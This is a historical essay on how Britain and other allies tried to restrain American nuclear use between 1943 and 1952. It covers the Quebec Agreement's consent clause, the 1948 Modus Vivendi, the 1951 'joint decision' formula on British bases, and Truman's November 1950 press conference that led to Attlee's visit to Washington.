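# Allied pressure as a restraint on American nuclear use

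## What the United States needed from its allies, and what they feared

The United States has not used a nuclear weapon in war since it dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945. Over the next three decades, American presidents and their advisers considered using nuclear weapons in conflicts over Korea, Indochina, the Taiwan Strait and Berlin. During those years the United States depended on its allies for airfields for its bombers, troops to fight beside its own and votes at the United Nations. Many of these allies worried that if the United States used the bomb, the retaliation would fall on them.

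Allied governments therefore tried to influence the American choice. It is not obvious whether dependence on allies held the United States back from using the bomb. Presidents had other reasons for restraint, and the allies who feared American bombs also relied on those bombs for their own defence.

### The military position in June 1950

North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June 1950. The United States then had nearly 300 atomic bombs and more than 260 aircraft able to deliver them to Soviet targets (Dingman 1988, *Atomic Diplomacy during the Korean War*). The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic device only in August 1949, and its bombers could reach American cities only on one-way missions. American intelligence also worried that a merchant ship could carry a bomb into an American harbour in its hold.

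The table below sets the American stockpile beside the Soviet one as Washington imagined it. The American totals come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*. The Soviet figures are an intelligence forecast for the middle of each year, which appears in the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a review of American strategy that officials completed in April 1950. (The council is the president's senior committee on foreign and military policy.)

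| Year | American stockpile | Soviet stockpile, as forecast in 1950 |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 299 | 10–20 |
| 1951 | 438 | 25–45 |
| 1952 | 841 | 45–90 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 70–135 |
| 1954 | 1,703 | 200 |

The American lead in bombs grew every year, yet the review treated 1954 as the dangerous date. It assumed that roughly half of the Soviet bombs sent out would reach their targets, and it judged that 100 bombs on American targets would seriously damage the country. By that estimate, the United States had about four years in which it could attack the Soviet Union without fear of a crippling reply. Its allies had no such period of safety, because they were closer and the Soviet Union needed far fewer bombs to ruin them.

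The stockpile was also harder to use than its size suggests. Dingman points out that when the Korean War began, the air force had no nuclear-configured aircraft outside the continental United States. The Pentagon did not have custody of complete bombs, and the State Department had not begun to negotiate for their deployment on foreign soil.

The main obstacle was distance. The Strategic Air Command (1950), the air force's long-range bombing arm, reported in a secret briefing to air force commanders in April 1950 that it had 512 bombers, about half of them able to carry an atomic bomb. Only 27 were B-36s, heavy bombers that could attack from North America. The other 485 were B-29 and B-50 medium bombers, which lacked the range to fly from the United States to most Soviet targets and back.

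The war plan therefore began by sending aircraft abroad. Within five days, 478 aircraft, including 349 bombers as well as fighters and reconnaissance aircraft, would fly to eight British airfields. They would pass through staging fields in Canada, Bermuda and the Azores, and collect atomic bombs from storage sites on the way. On the sixth day, 201 bombers would take off from Britain and ten from North America. Those numbers somewhat exaggerate Britain's share of the attack, because two to four supporting bombers would normally fly with each one that carried a bomb. The share of targets is a fairer measure, and bombers from Britain were assigned 26 of the 32 in the first strike.

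The plan also assumed the cooperation of countries other than Britain. The southern half of the British-based force would cross France, Italy and the Balkans on its way to the Soviet border, and some of the bombers would land afterwards at staging bases in the Middle East. Even the B-36s might need foreign bases, because cold made their Alaskan airfield unusable in midwinter, and if they started from South Dakota they would have to stage through the Middle East.

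The British airfields were in poor shape. Three near Oxford had runways too short for B-29s, and the anti-aircraft defence consisted of a few .50-calibre machine guns. The command hoped to strike all 123 targets on its list within 30 days, provided the British bases "remain tenable".

By 1953, according to the U.S. Air Force's *The Emergence of the Strategic Air Command*, a ring of overseas bases ran from Greenland to North Africa. The navy had also modified some aircraft carriers to carry nuclear weapons. The United States still needed host countries, but it had more of them, so any one government's refusal probably mattered less than a British refusal would have in 1950.

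### What the allies feared

Allied bases were valuable because of their location, which also made them targets. Exposure is an ally's risk that an enemy will strike it in reprisal for something the United States does. Winston Churchill, then leader of the opposition, gave the classic example on 15 February 1951, when he told the House of Commons that the American atomic base in East Anglia had made Britain "the target, and perhaps the bull's eye" of a Soviet attack. Hansard (1951), the official record of parliamentary debates, also shows him repeating his argument from the year before that if the United States had 1,000 bombs and Russia had 50, and those 50 fell on Britain, it would suffer far beyond anything it had ever endured. The figures were an illustration, but they show why American superiority did little to reassure London. A state with few bombs and short range would use them on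 the airfields from which the attack was coming, and on the cities around them.

American officials saw the problem too. They expected that a substantial Soviet stockpile, used by surprise, could devastate the British Isles and so deprive the West of their use as a base. In the same review, the National Security Council raised the possibility that Britain, with its weak air defences, might soon be unreliable for launching most of the American attack. The Council's concern there was losing a base, whereas the British faced the destruction of their country.

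The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, thought that Soviet bombers might already be able to reach some targets in Alaska, Canada and the United States. In 1950 the United States was therefore vulnerable too, but far less so than its allies. Continental Western Europe also risked occupation, since the Joint Chiefs doubted that even a completely successful atomic offensive would stop the Soviet army.

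Japan was in a similar position on the other side of Asia. It hosted American forces under the postwar occupation, and Tokyo is less than 700 miles from the Soviet port of Vladivostok. Targets in Japan were well within reach if the Soviets wanted to retaliate for an American strike in the Far East.

Exposure increased two opposite fears among the allies. Entrapment is the fear that a protector will drag its ally into the protector's own war. Britain risked this in 1950. It had sent troops to Korea, and if Washington had widened that war to the Soviet Union, the bombers would have left from English airfields whether or not London thought the cause worth it. Abandonment is the fear that the protector will leave its ally undefended. Churchill voiced this fear in the same speech in which he called Britain the bull's eye, warning that Americans who thought Western Europe indefensible might come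 back into favour if the Europeans failed to build an effective army.

The political scientist Glenn Snyder's *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984) is the standard account of the tension between the two fears. *Atomic Assurance* (Lanoszka 2018) explains the trade-off from the protector's side. A strong commitment may embolden an ally and pull the protector into a war it does not want, while a weak one leaves the ally doubting the promise and may tempt the enemy to attack. Allies faced a similar trade-off, because whatever bound the Americans more tightly to their defence also tied them more tightly to American wars.

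Few allied governments wanted the United States to set its nuclear weapons aside altogether, because they relied on extended deterrence, the American threat to use nuclear weapons to protect an ally. For Western Europe in 1950, that threat substituted for armies that did not yet exist. The National Security Council rejected a pledge never to use atomic weapons first, partly because allies would read it as "a clear indication that we intended to abandon them". Lanoszka argues that allies put more trust in American troops stationed on their territory than in written promises or even nuclear weapons deployed nearby. So although American airfields made allies targets for Soviet attack, they were also evidence that the Americans meant to stay.

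Allied governments usually sought a say in the decision, through either consultation or consent. Consultation is a promise to hear an ally's view before acting, and it leaves the decision with the United States. British governments pressed for a formal consultation agreement from 1950, the year Prime Minister Clement Attlee flew to Washington to see President Harry Truman. *Great Britain, the United States, and Consultation over Use of the Atomic Bomb* (Jones 2011) recounts these efforts and the Americans' determination to keep the freedom to decide alone. A right of consent lets an ally forbid nuclear use. Britain held this right on paper from 1943 to 1948, under a wartime agreement between Churchill and President Franklin Roosevelt.

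### What allies could withhold

Even without a right of consent, a government may have leverage if it can do or withhold something that would make an American action harder or impossible. American allies had four sources of leverage.

The most tangible thing the United States needed from its allies was territory. Host governments set the terms on which American forces could operate from their soil, and other governments controlled the air routes between those bases and the Soviet Union. On 21 February 1951 a member of Parliament asked Attlee by what agreement the United States had an atomic base in East Anglia, and who would compensate people for lives or property lost in an accident or a wartime attack. Attlee replied in a written answer, recorded in Hansard, that American air units would remain as long as both governments considered this to be in the interest of their common defence. Taken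 literally, that let Britain end the arrangement, but Attlee did not say who would decide how the aircraft were used while they remained.

Their territory gave allies more leverage over some uses of the bomb than others. The British airfields mattered for general war, the official 1950s term for all-out war with the Soviet Union. They mattered much less for tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes on forces or bases in a local war such as Korea. The United States could launch those strikes from Guam or Okinawa, which it controlled, or from Japan, which was occupied until 1952 and in no position to refuse. The weight of a British objection to using the bomb in Korea therefore came from the chance that a local war would spread.

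Allies could also withhold troops. Britain's contribution in Korea was small. Churchill called it a token force and complained that the government had taken over three months to produce a single brigade group. Withdrawing it would have made little difference on the battlefield. Withdrawing troops would have mattered more in Europe, where any ground defence would need European soldiers.

The third thing the United States needed from its allies was political backing. It fought in Korea under the authority of the United Nations and presented the war as collective resistance to aggression. When Truman's cabinet discussed the atomic bomb on 7 July 1950, the director of the Central Intelligence Agency, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, suggested asking the United Nations to approve its use. Truman declined to make such an open threat. Hillenkoetter's proposal suggests that some officials valued international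 approval even for using the bomb.

The fourth need was cooperation in a wider war, and it was probably the most important. American planners expected such a war to be long even with an atomic offensive, so industrial output would matter. The review of April 1950 put the annual production of the European members of the North Atlantic alliance at 84 billion dollars, against 65 billion for the Soviet Union and 250 billion for the United States. Losing Western Europe, or finding it neutral, would have changed this balance. Jones concludes that American officials were impatient with British caution but recognised an overriding need for allied support in general war, and that this need meant British views could restrain them.

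Using any of the four would hurt the ally itself. An ally that closed its airfields or recalled its soldiers weakened its own protection and might bring on the abandonment it feared. The record should therefore contain few open threats, though American officials could still take account of what an ally might do even if no one had threatened it.

### How to tell whether allies made a difference

To show that allies restrained the United States in a particular crisis, a historian has to determine whether American leaders seriously considered using nuclear weapons, whether officials cited allies when they rejected the idea, and whether their other reasons would have been enough without the allies. A contingency plan is weak evidence of serious consideration, since military staffs plan for many things that nobody intends to do. Evidence that the president or his senior advisers discussed nuclear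 use as a real option is much stronger.

The last question is hard to answer because officials usually had several reasons at once, and no one can rerun a crisis without the allies. An official might also cite allied opinion to support a conclusion he had reached on other grounds, or leave it out because everyone present took it for granted.

At the start of the Korean War, on the evening of 25 June 1950, Truman asked the air force chief of staff, Hoyt Vandenberg, whether American planes could "take out" Soviet bases near Korea. Vandenberg said that they could, but only with atomic bombs, and Truman ordered plans for an atomic attack in case the Soviet Union entered the fighting. Nobody present objected. Two weeks later General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, suggested putting atomic weapons at the disposal of Douglas MacArthur, the American commander in the Far East, but the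 Joint Chiefs set the idea aside.

Nuclear use was therefore under serious discussion, at least briefly. Dingman attributes the Joint Chiefs' choice to their doubts about MacArthur's judgement, their unwillingness to let Korea disrupt the priority they gave to Europe, and their reluctance to use the bomb in a way that seemed unlikely to be decisive. None of these reasons was an objection from an ally. The priority given to Europe did concern allies, since American forces there would be defending them, but it was an American judgement about where the greater danger lay. On this evidence, the Joint Chiefs had enough reason to hold back in July 1950 without any pressure from abroad.

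## Britain's right of consent and the bases that replaced it, 1943 to 1952

For more than four years, Britain had the right on paper to forbid American use of the atomic bomb. It gave up that right in January 1948, a few months before American bombers arrived on English airfields for the Berlin crisis. British governments then spent almost four years trying to recover part of it through negotiations over those airfields. They gained a say over whether the Americans could fly from British soil, but not over atomic attacks launched from elsewhere.

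### How Britain used its right

Roosevelt and Churchill created Britain's right of consent in the secret *Quebec Agreement* of 19 August 1943, which joined their countries' atomic projects. They reasoned that building the same plants on both sides of the Atlantic would waste resources, so the United States would carry most of the cost. They agreed that neither country would ever use the bomb against the other, and that neither would use it against third parties "without each other's consent".

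The promise bound both countries, but in practice it restricted only the United States, because only the United States was building the plants to make bombs. Churchill also made a large concession when he gave up any claim to postwar industrial or commercial benefits beyond what the president considered fair. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a paper Arneson wrote as a State Department adviser, quotes the passage.

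Britain exercised its right of consent once. On 30 April 1945 Field Marshal Sir Henry Maitland Wilson, a British military representative in Washington, warned London that the Americans would soon need Britain's view on using the bomb. Churchill took nearly three weeks to comment and almost another month to return the draft of Wilson's instructions, then initialled the final text on 1 July (Hymans, 2009, *Britain and Hiroshima*).

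On 4 July 1945, twelve days before the first test of the bomb, Wilson gave Britain's consent at a Pentagon meeting of the Combined Policy Committee, the American, British and Canadian body that oversaw the joint project. According to the U.S. State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945), the members took note, then discussed what to disclose about the weapon and what Truman might tell Stalin. Wilson set no limit on the number of bombs or the choice of targets.

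### Why ministers did not refuse

Historians have explained this easy consent in two main ways. The British official historians John Ehrman and Margaret Gowing thought that ministers knew they were too weak to refuse, and hoped that good behaviour would keep atomic cooperation going after the war. The American historians Martin Sherwin and Barton Bernstein argued that Churchill wanted the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet Union.

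Hymans objects that both explanations treat Britain as a single decision-maker, when Churchill had made sure that hardly anyone else knew enough to form a view. He refused to brief the Cabinet, the service ministers or the Chiefs of Staff fully. When Sir John Anderson, his administrator for the project, pleaded for more people to be told, Churchill wrote in the margin, "What can they do about it?" Attlee, who became prime minister less than two weeks before Hiroshima, said he had known "absolutely nothing" about the weapon.

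The few advisers who did know had misgivings. In March 1944 Anderson told Churchill that the world faced a choice between international control of atomic energy and an arms race with the Soviet Union. He suggested inviting the Russians to help design a system of control. Churchill refused, and refused again in April. Anderson and his allies then arranged for the Danish physicist Niels Bohr to put the case in person, but Churchill kept interrupting Bohr to talk about other things. "He scolded us like two schoolboys," Bohr said later. In 1945 Lord Halifax, the ambassador in Washington, on his own initiative raised with the American secretary of war, Henry Stimson, the idea of giving Japan 48 hours' warning.

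These men wanted diplomacy and a warning first, but none of them proposed to withhold consent outright. Hymans thinks Churchill overruled them because he did not yet understand what the bomb was. When Churchill approved the British project in 1941, he remarked that he was quite content with existing explosives. By Hymans's account, he changed his mind only when he received the full report of the test on 22 July 1945, eighteen days after Wilson had given Britain's consent. Until then, Churchill had valued the partnership itself, as a step towards a permanent union of the two countries.

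This interpretation of Churchill's thinking rests largely on delays and silences, and Hymans concedes that there is little solid proof for any account of his motives before the Potsdam conference in July. The evidence about his advisers is firmer. Hymans also finds it hard to imagine Britain vetoing the bomb's use if the Americans were determined to go ahead. Nobody in London tried, so the events of 1945 cannot show whether a veto would have stopped them.

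### How the right ended

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 sharply restricted the atomic information that American officials could share, even with the British. Congress passed the act without knowing what Roosevelt had promised Churchill.

The State Department already wanted to end the wartime promises of mutual consent. *Atomic Shield*, Hewlett and Duncan's official history of the American Atomic Energy Commission, describes a meeting early in 1947 between Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and Roger Makins, a British diplomat about to return to London. Makins asked for more information on atomic energy, and Acheson asked what he would think of erasing the promises. Makins saw no objection, if that formed part of a larger settlement. In this account, a British diplomat was treating the right of consent as something to trade months before the Americans formally asked Britain to give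 it up.

On 12 May 1947 Acheson told the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy about the promise. Two Republican senators, Bourke Hickenlooper and Arthur Vandenberg, were outraged to find that a foreign government held a veto over the most powerful American weapon. They were already angry because they had learned a week earlier that half of the uranium ore from the Belgian Congo, on which the American bomb programme depended, was going to Britain. Hickenlooper wrote to the secretary of state, George Marshall, that the agreement was "intolerable". Vandenberg said he would accept no arrangement that obliged the United States even to consult another nation.

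In November Robert Lovett, Acheson's successor, told the two senators that Britain had wanted the promise partly because it feared reprisals if the United States used the bomb in a European war. This account comes from *Memorandum of Conversation*, Defense Secretary Forrestal's own record of the meeting. The senators therefore knew that the clause protected Britain from the consequences of an American decision, but they still wanted it removed.

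Britain held a stockpile of about 3,200 tons of uranium, a share of future Congo ore, and influence with the governments of Belgium and South Africa. Hewlett and Duncan write that without Britain's stocks and its share of the ore, American plants could have run at only a fraction of capacity. Britain was nearly bankrupt and needed American money, and Congress was about to vote on the Marshall Plan, the American programme to rebuild Europe.

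Vandenberg wanted to make uranium a condition of aid. Marshall and his planning chief, George Kennan, refused to link the two because they expected an outcry if the trade became known. But Vandenberg warned that he would propose conditions on aid to Britain if the talks failed. When negotiations opened on 10 December, Lovett told the British and Canadians that Congress might intervene unless the three countries settled their differences. The British therefore understood that aid was tied to uranium, whether or not this was written into the agreement.

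The two sides bargained hardest over ore. Lovett (1948), in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, told the Joint Committee that the British had arrived with Cabinet instructions not to ship any of their stockpile. The Americans answered that no part of the Western world could feel secure if an ore shortage held back American bomb production. Makins and a colleague returned to London to put this argument to ministers, and the Cabinet gave way. There was no comparable fight over consent. Hewlett and Duncan write that the British and Canadians heard Lovett's proposal to end the wartime agreements on the bomb "without surprise".

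The three governments approved the new arrangement on 7 January 1948. Edmund Gullion, an American official, suggested calling it a *modus vivendi*. Diplomats mostly used the term for adversaries whom circumstances had forced to get along, so his British and Canadian colleagues disliked it, though Gullion privately thought it accurate.

Under the Modus Vivendi, Britain gave up its right of consent and its claim to Congo ore for 1948 and 1949, and agreed to make up any American shortfall from its own stockpile. In return it received technical information in nine fields, including health and safety and the design of some power reactors, so far as American law allowed. The Combined Policy Committee remained in place, but the president lost his power to decide what commercial use of atomic energy was fair to Britain.

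Lovett told the committee that the exchange of information was "heavily loaded in our favor". Arneson later acknowledged that the Americans had been more restrictive with it than Britain would have liked. The British therefore gave up their right of consent for little in return. They may not have valued it much. The right was secret, so no minister could invoke it in public, and a government that needed American money and information was unlikely ever to use it.

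The secrecy lasted for years. Hansard records a member of the Commons insisting on 22 March 1951 that the wartime understanding still gave Britain "a right to be consulted over the use of atomic bombs". Britain had in fact held a stronger right, that of consent, but it had lapsed three years earlier. When Churchill wrote to Attlee about the subject in February 1951, British and American officials worked out together how Attlee should reply. Jones thinks the exchange between Churchill and Attlee probably led Churchill to leave the Quebec Agreement out of the fifth volume of his war memoirs.

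### Bombers without written terms

The United States was gaining the use of British territory while Britain's right of consent was disappearing. *American bomb in Britain* (2016) traces the arrangement to the summer of 1946, when an agreement allowed the American air force to prepare atomic strikes on the Soviet Union from airfields in England.

Truman sent B-29s across the Atlantic in 1948, after the Soviet Union blockaded the western sectors of Berlin. They were similar to the aircraft that had bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but Dingman notes that they had not been fitted to carry atomic bombs. The press reported a training mission, but most observers took it as a show of resolve. American officials doubted at the time that the bombers had done much to end the blockade. Within a few years, they remembered the episode as proof that atomic weapons could be effective without being used or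 openly threatened.

On 8 July 1950, two weeks into the Korean War, Curtis LeMay, the head of the Strategic Air Command, received orders that in effect repeated the 1948 deployment of bombers to Britain. The Truman administration wanted to show that it meant to prevail in Korea. This time it asked Britain to accept bombers carrying every part of the atomic bomb except the nuclear core. Once they were in place, only the cores would have to cross the ocean.

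Attlee had doubts, but the Cabinet agreed on condition that the move look routine. That condition limited the risk of alarming Moscow or the British public, and it gave London no say in what would happen if the nuclear cores followed. Yet Britain was in a strong position to ask for a say, because the American war plan depended on its airfields. More than a year later, British officials looked for the terms on which the Americans could use the bases in war and found only a note of a conversation between Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary in 1948, and the American ambassador, Lewis Douglas.

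### The talks of September 1951

Truman had promised Attlee orally in December 1950 that he would consult Britain before using the bomb, but Attlee had nothing on paper that he could show Parliament. In September 1951 his new foreign secretary, Herbert Morrison, raised the problem with Acheson, by then secretary of state. According to *Memorandum of Conversation*, the American diplomat Jessup's record of the meeting, Morrison said it would be very bad if the British learned only after a bomb had dropped that the Americans had used bases in Britain.

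Acheson saw no difficulty about consulting Britain before American forces used bases there, but he treated American action from anywhere else differently. If someone asked the president whether any agreement prohibited him from using the bomb, Acheson said, the president had to be able to answer "no". He added that if the Soviet Union bombed Chicago, the United States would retaliate without waiting.

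Later that week Sir Oliver Franks, the British ambassador, met Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning. Franks said the British government was worried because Britain and its overseas territories would matter in any general war, its people would have to enter such a war with a clear conscience, and the Soviet army could quickly overrun most of Western Europe.

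The discussion of bases took a few minutes. H. Freeman Matthews, a senior State Department official, said that the United States would obviously need British agreement before using British bases for military operations. Bradley agreed, and added that in the early stages of a war the United States did not intend to use anybody's territory without consent. This gave Franks what he needed for Parliament, but he did not think it solved his problem. He agreed with Nitze that the real question was much wider, and called the problem of Britain's control over its own bases "essentially illusory". Presumably he meant that nobody disputed that control, and that a war starting elsewhere would reach Britain whether or not the bombers had flown from British bases.

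The Americans conceded almost nothing on the wider question. Nitze's own account of the meeting, *Memorandum of Conversation*, records that Franks asked for talks when a particular crisis arose, talks about crises that might arise later, and talks about general principles. Nitze would agree only if Britain accepted that the United States was merely stating a present intention to talk, and was making no commitment on general war, on atomic weapons, or even on holding the talks. Franks suggested that stating an intention was a kind of commitment, and Nitze said it was not.

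Air Marshal Sir William Elliot, who attended with Franks, said bluntly that "general war" was a euphemism for using the atomic bomb. Nitze wanted to keep the two separate because the United States might use the bomb in a local war, and he gave Yugoslavia as an example. Both governments had thought atomic weapons might conceivably keep a conflict there from spreading, though the Americans then thought the weapons probably would not. Franks replied that he would certainly expect consultation in such a case, since local use might bring on general war. Bradley mentioned that the two governments were already discussing Yugoslavia. Neither he nor Nitze promised anything more.

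These talks are good evidence of how far allied pressure could move Washington in 1951. The Americans readily conceded Britain's control over its own soil, but they resisted even a promise to consult about using the bomb, the act that most endangered Britain.

### The "joint decision" formula

The two governments agreed on wording in October 1951, at the very end of Attlee's time in office. Churchill, who returned to power that month, gave the wording to the Commons on 6 December 1951, and he and Truman included it in their joint communiqué of 9 January 1952. In the text that the U.S. State Department published, any emergency use of the bases was to be "a matter for joint decision" by the two governments "in the light of ...". Harold Macmillan, a later prime minister, explained that the understanding "depended upon no formal document" (Hansard, 1957).

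Read literally, "joint decision" required both governments to agree, so Britain had something close to a right of consent over flights from its own airfields. However, nobody defined an emergency or settled what would happen if London and Washington disagreed. The closing words also left room for Acheson's example of Chicago, in which there might be no time for a joint decision. Churchill avoided a direct question about a possible disagreement by reciting the formula. According to Hansard, a member had asked him whether the Americans would have to withdraw their atomic bombers if they entered a war that Britain wanted no part in.

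The formula is broader than the old right in one respect, because it applies to any use of the bases in an emergency, not only to nuclear weapons, as a prime minister's answer in Hansard's *United States Bases, United Kingdom* confirms. It is otherwise much narrower. The Quebec Agreement had covered the bomb wherever the United States might use it, but the formula gave Britain no say over a strike from anywhere outside Britain, including the Pacific bases that mattered most for a war in Asia.

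The agreement also does not govern what American forces do on the bases short of using them. In December 1957 an MP asked Macmillan which part of it regulated the United States' decision to put its bombers in Britain on fifteen-minute alert. Macmillan answered, according to Hansard, that the understanding did not cover the readiness of the forces there. The United States could therefore bring its bombers in Britain close to take-off during a crisis in which London had no part, making the airfields a more urgent target for the Soviet Union.

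According to an account published by ABC-CLIO, British leaders used their strategic position to try to win back the veto, or at least a strong right of consultation, and helped to restrain Washington even without one. They had leverage because the United States could not be sure of fighting a general war without forward bases until it had long-range and submarine-launched missiles in the early 1960s. By 1952 they had obtained a formula that fell well short of the veto. If British views did restrain the Americans, it was probably because the United States needed allied support more broadly, not because of the formula.

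American officials later confirmed the wording readily, which suggests that they thought they were giving up little. In March 1953 Anthony Eden, Churchill's foreign secretary, asked the new Eisenhower administration to restate it. The American record, in the National Security Archive's *Use of United Kingdom Bases and Consultation with the United Kingdom* (1953), shows that Secretary of State John Foster Dulles agreed on the spot after an aide told him that the Defense Department had no objection. Eden also wanted a private assurance that Eisenhower would consult Churchill before using atomic weapons anywhere, and he stressed that Britain was not asking for a veto. Dulles would say only that this was for the president to decide, and that any such promise would bind Eisenhower personally and not his successors.

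Attlee and Churchill had negotiated the 1952 wording for bombers that were later retired, but the British government still relied on it in the 1980s. In May 1986 a member of Parliament asked for the terms on which the United States could use conventional weapons based in Britain, and a defence minister referred him to the 1952 communiqué (Hansard, 1986). Five weeks earlier, American F-111 bombers had taken off from English airfields to attack Libya, with Margaret Thatcher's agreement. France had refused to let them cross its territory, so they flew around France and Spain, which lengthened the mission but did not stop it.

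## Attlee's flight to Washington, December 1950

Truman made his oral promise to Attlee during five days of talks in Washington, at one of the worst moments of the Korean War. Chinese troops had entered Korea in large numbers by the end of October 1950. On 27 November they launched a major attack, and the next day MacArthur announced that his forces faced an "entirely new war" against 200,000 men. The United Nations army began to retreat from North Korea, with two British brigades fighting in the rearguard. Chinese forces trapped a unit of Royal Marine commandos near the Chosin Reservoir, and it had to fight its way to the coast.

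### The State Department's papers of November 1950

American officials had begun considering the use of the bomb against Chinese troops several weeks earlier. On 4 November Nitze sent Acheson a memorandum on the subject. He thought that a bomb aimed only at military targets would do little harm to civilians and might help the United Nations forces, but he advised against it (Pauly, *Containing the Atom*, 2010). The Americans were fighting under United Nations authority, so using the bomb would have "world-wide repercussions" and could put the United States in a "disadvantageous moral position". On 9 November the State Department produced a top-secret memorandum, *Questions to be Considered Regarding Possible U.S. Use of the Atomic Bomb* (1950).

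By the middle of the month, officials just below Acheson's level had rejected using the bomb. According to Dingman, they expected it to shatter the unity of the United Nations, reduce respect for the United States in Asia and possibly bring war with China, and they thought no military gain would justify those consequences.

American officials wanted to preserve unity among governments that included America's main allies. About two weeks before Truman publicly alarmed those governments, the officials already saw losing their support as a drawback of using the bomb. It was one of several drawbacks, and the risk of war with China would have worried Washington even if it had had no allies.

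Senior army staff officers stopped short of recommending that the Joint Chiefs seek approval to send atomic bombs across the Pacific. Dingman thinks they were probably uncertain what China intended and unsure that a bomb exploding in the air would do much against small units.

### Truman's press conference

Truman met reporters at 10:30 on the morning of 30 November. According to the transcript published by the Truman Library (1950), he read a statement on the Chinese attack and then took questions. A reporter asked whether attacks in Manchuria, on the Chinese side of the border, would depend on action in the United Nations. Truman said they would depend on it entirely. He added that the United States would take whatever steps were necessary to meet the military situation, and a reporter asked whether that included the atomic bomb.

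Truman said, "That includes every weapon that we have." Asked whether this meant active consideration of the bomb, he answered, "There has always been active consideration of its use." He added that he did not want to see it used, calling it a terrible weapon that harmed innocent men, women and children.

A few questions later a reporter gave Truman a chance to withdraw the remark, and he repeated it. When another asked whether he meant military or civilian targets, he said that was for the military to decide. He also said that the United States would not need United Nations authorisation to use the bomb, and that the commander in the field, who was then MacArthur, would "have charge of the use of the weapons".

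Truman was wrong about MacArthur's authority, and the White House issued a correction the same day. It said that by law only the president could authorise the use of the bomb, and that he had not done so. If he ever did, the field commander would be in charge of its "tactical delivery". But the White House did not retract Truman's remark about active consideration, and said only that considering the use of any weapon was "always implicit in the very possession of that weapon".

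Truman's senior foreign policy advisers had suggested the correction because they feared that people would think the atomic bombing of China was imminent, according to a press report in New Zealand's *Wanganui Chronicle* (Papers Past, *Truman's Statement Clarified*). The report also quotes an Asian official at the United Nations, who said privately after hearing the news, "that means a third world war".

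Pauly suggests that Truman may have felt trapped by the question. If he had said publicly that he was not considering the bomb, the Soviet Union might have taken the American deterrent less seriously. This could explain why he refused to rule it out, but not why he said MacArthur had a power that belonged to the president. That remark was more likely a slip under rapid questioning.

### The alarm in the Commons

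Truman spoke at mid-afternoon London time, during the second day of a House of Commons debate on foreign affairs. Members read the first reports on the news agency tape. According to Hansard (1950), the Labour member Harold Lever said he was shocked at the "levity" with which the president seemed to treat the bomb. Another member objected that House rules did not allow attacks on the head of a friendly state, but the deputy speaker ruled that expressing shock was not an attack.

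R. A. Butler, who closed the debate for the Conservatives, expressed "very great disquiet" that the commander in the field might decide whether to use the bomb. He urged Attlee to send a senior minister to the United States, or perhaps go himself, so that the British people could be sure "that they are helping to decide their own fate". Both main parties expressed this fear of entrapment that evening.

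Attlee passed on the White House correction when he replied at 9:30. He then said that nobody could take such a decision on behalf of the United Nations "without the fullest prior consultation" with the states whose forces were fighting in Korea. He asked for this consultation on behalf of every government with troops in the war, without claiming a right of consent. Finally, he announced that he had proposed a visit to Truman. The next morning the home secretary, Chuter Ede, told the House that he had heard on the wireless at eleven o'clock that Truman was pleased with the suggestion (Hansard (1950)).

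Historians usually link the visit to Truman's press conference. Dingman writes that Attlee presumably wanted "to get Truman's finger off the nuclear trigger". But Churchill told the Commons two weeks later that he understood Attlee had decided to go earlier in the day, before Truman's remarks reached London. Attlee said that he had been considering a visit for some time, and that the debate and the grave news from Korea had made the moment right. The bomb certainly made the trip seem more urgent to the public, but on this evidence Attlee would probably have gone anyway.

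### The positions before the talks

American officials prepared for Attlee's questions about the bomb in a short position paper, which Acheson discussed with Truman and which is attached to Jessup's *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large (Jessup)* (1950). They expected the British to insist that the United States should not use the bomb without consulting them, "and probably without agreement", and to strongly oppose its use in China. Their first recommendation was "that no commitment be made restricting the action of the U.S."

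The officials planned to reassure Attlee without promising him anything. Most of their other recommendations were points for Truman to stress. He was to say that he did not want to use the bomb, that he understood the dire consequences for everyone, and that he wished and expected to move in step with the British. The officials added in brackets that Britain's role in the matter required this last point. They also left room to reconsider the American position after the first discussions.

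The Joint Chiefs prepared their own advice on 4 December, the day Attlee arrived. Dingman reports that they recommended telling him the United States had "no intention" of using nuclear weapons in Korea unless it needed them to protect an evacuation of United Nations forces or to prevent a "major military disaster". Both situations were plausible at the time, since troops were retreating on both sides of the peninsula and the forces near the Chosin Reservoir had not yet escaped. If the Americans had used the bomb to cover an evacuation, British soldiers would have been among those evacuating.

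Canada, the third partner in the wartime atomic project, had set out its position the day before, in a Department of External Affairs memorandum of 3 December. *Korea and the Atomic Bomb* (University of Toronto, 1950) summarises it. The department thought that military men might see the bomb as just another weapon but the public did not, and that using it would have serious psychological and political effects. It feared for the unity of the Atlantic alliance, worried that the war in Korea could become a third world war, and wanted Washington to consult other United Nations countries. It also argued that using the bomb in Korea would waste the "ultimate strategic weapon in an area of secondary importance".

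This last argument was about strategy rather than morality. If the Americans used the bomb in Korea and it failed to decide the war, it would presumably become a weaker deterrent against an attack on Europe or Canada. A Pentagon staff study had similarly concluded in July that unused bombs were worth far more as a general deterrent than any uncertain result they might produce in Korea. Because American planners and a worried ally reached this conclusion separately, the ally's objection alone cannot explain why the Americans held back.

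### The first four meetings

The State Department's *Meetings of President Truman and Prime Minister Attlee, at Washington, December 4–8* lists six meetings between the two leaders in five days. The first was at the White House on the afternoon of Monday 4 December, and the second was on the presidential yacht *Williamsburg* on Tuesday. Attlee's side included Field Marshal Sir William Slim, the head of the British army, Franks, Makins, and Lord Tedder, the senior British officer in Washington. Truman's side included Acheson, Bradley and George Marshall, now secretary of defense.

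Attlee told Parliament afterwards that the first meetings dealt with the Far East. The two meetings on Wednesday dealt with economic problems, Western Europe and faster rearmament, and nobody discussed Korea at either, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on them.

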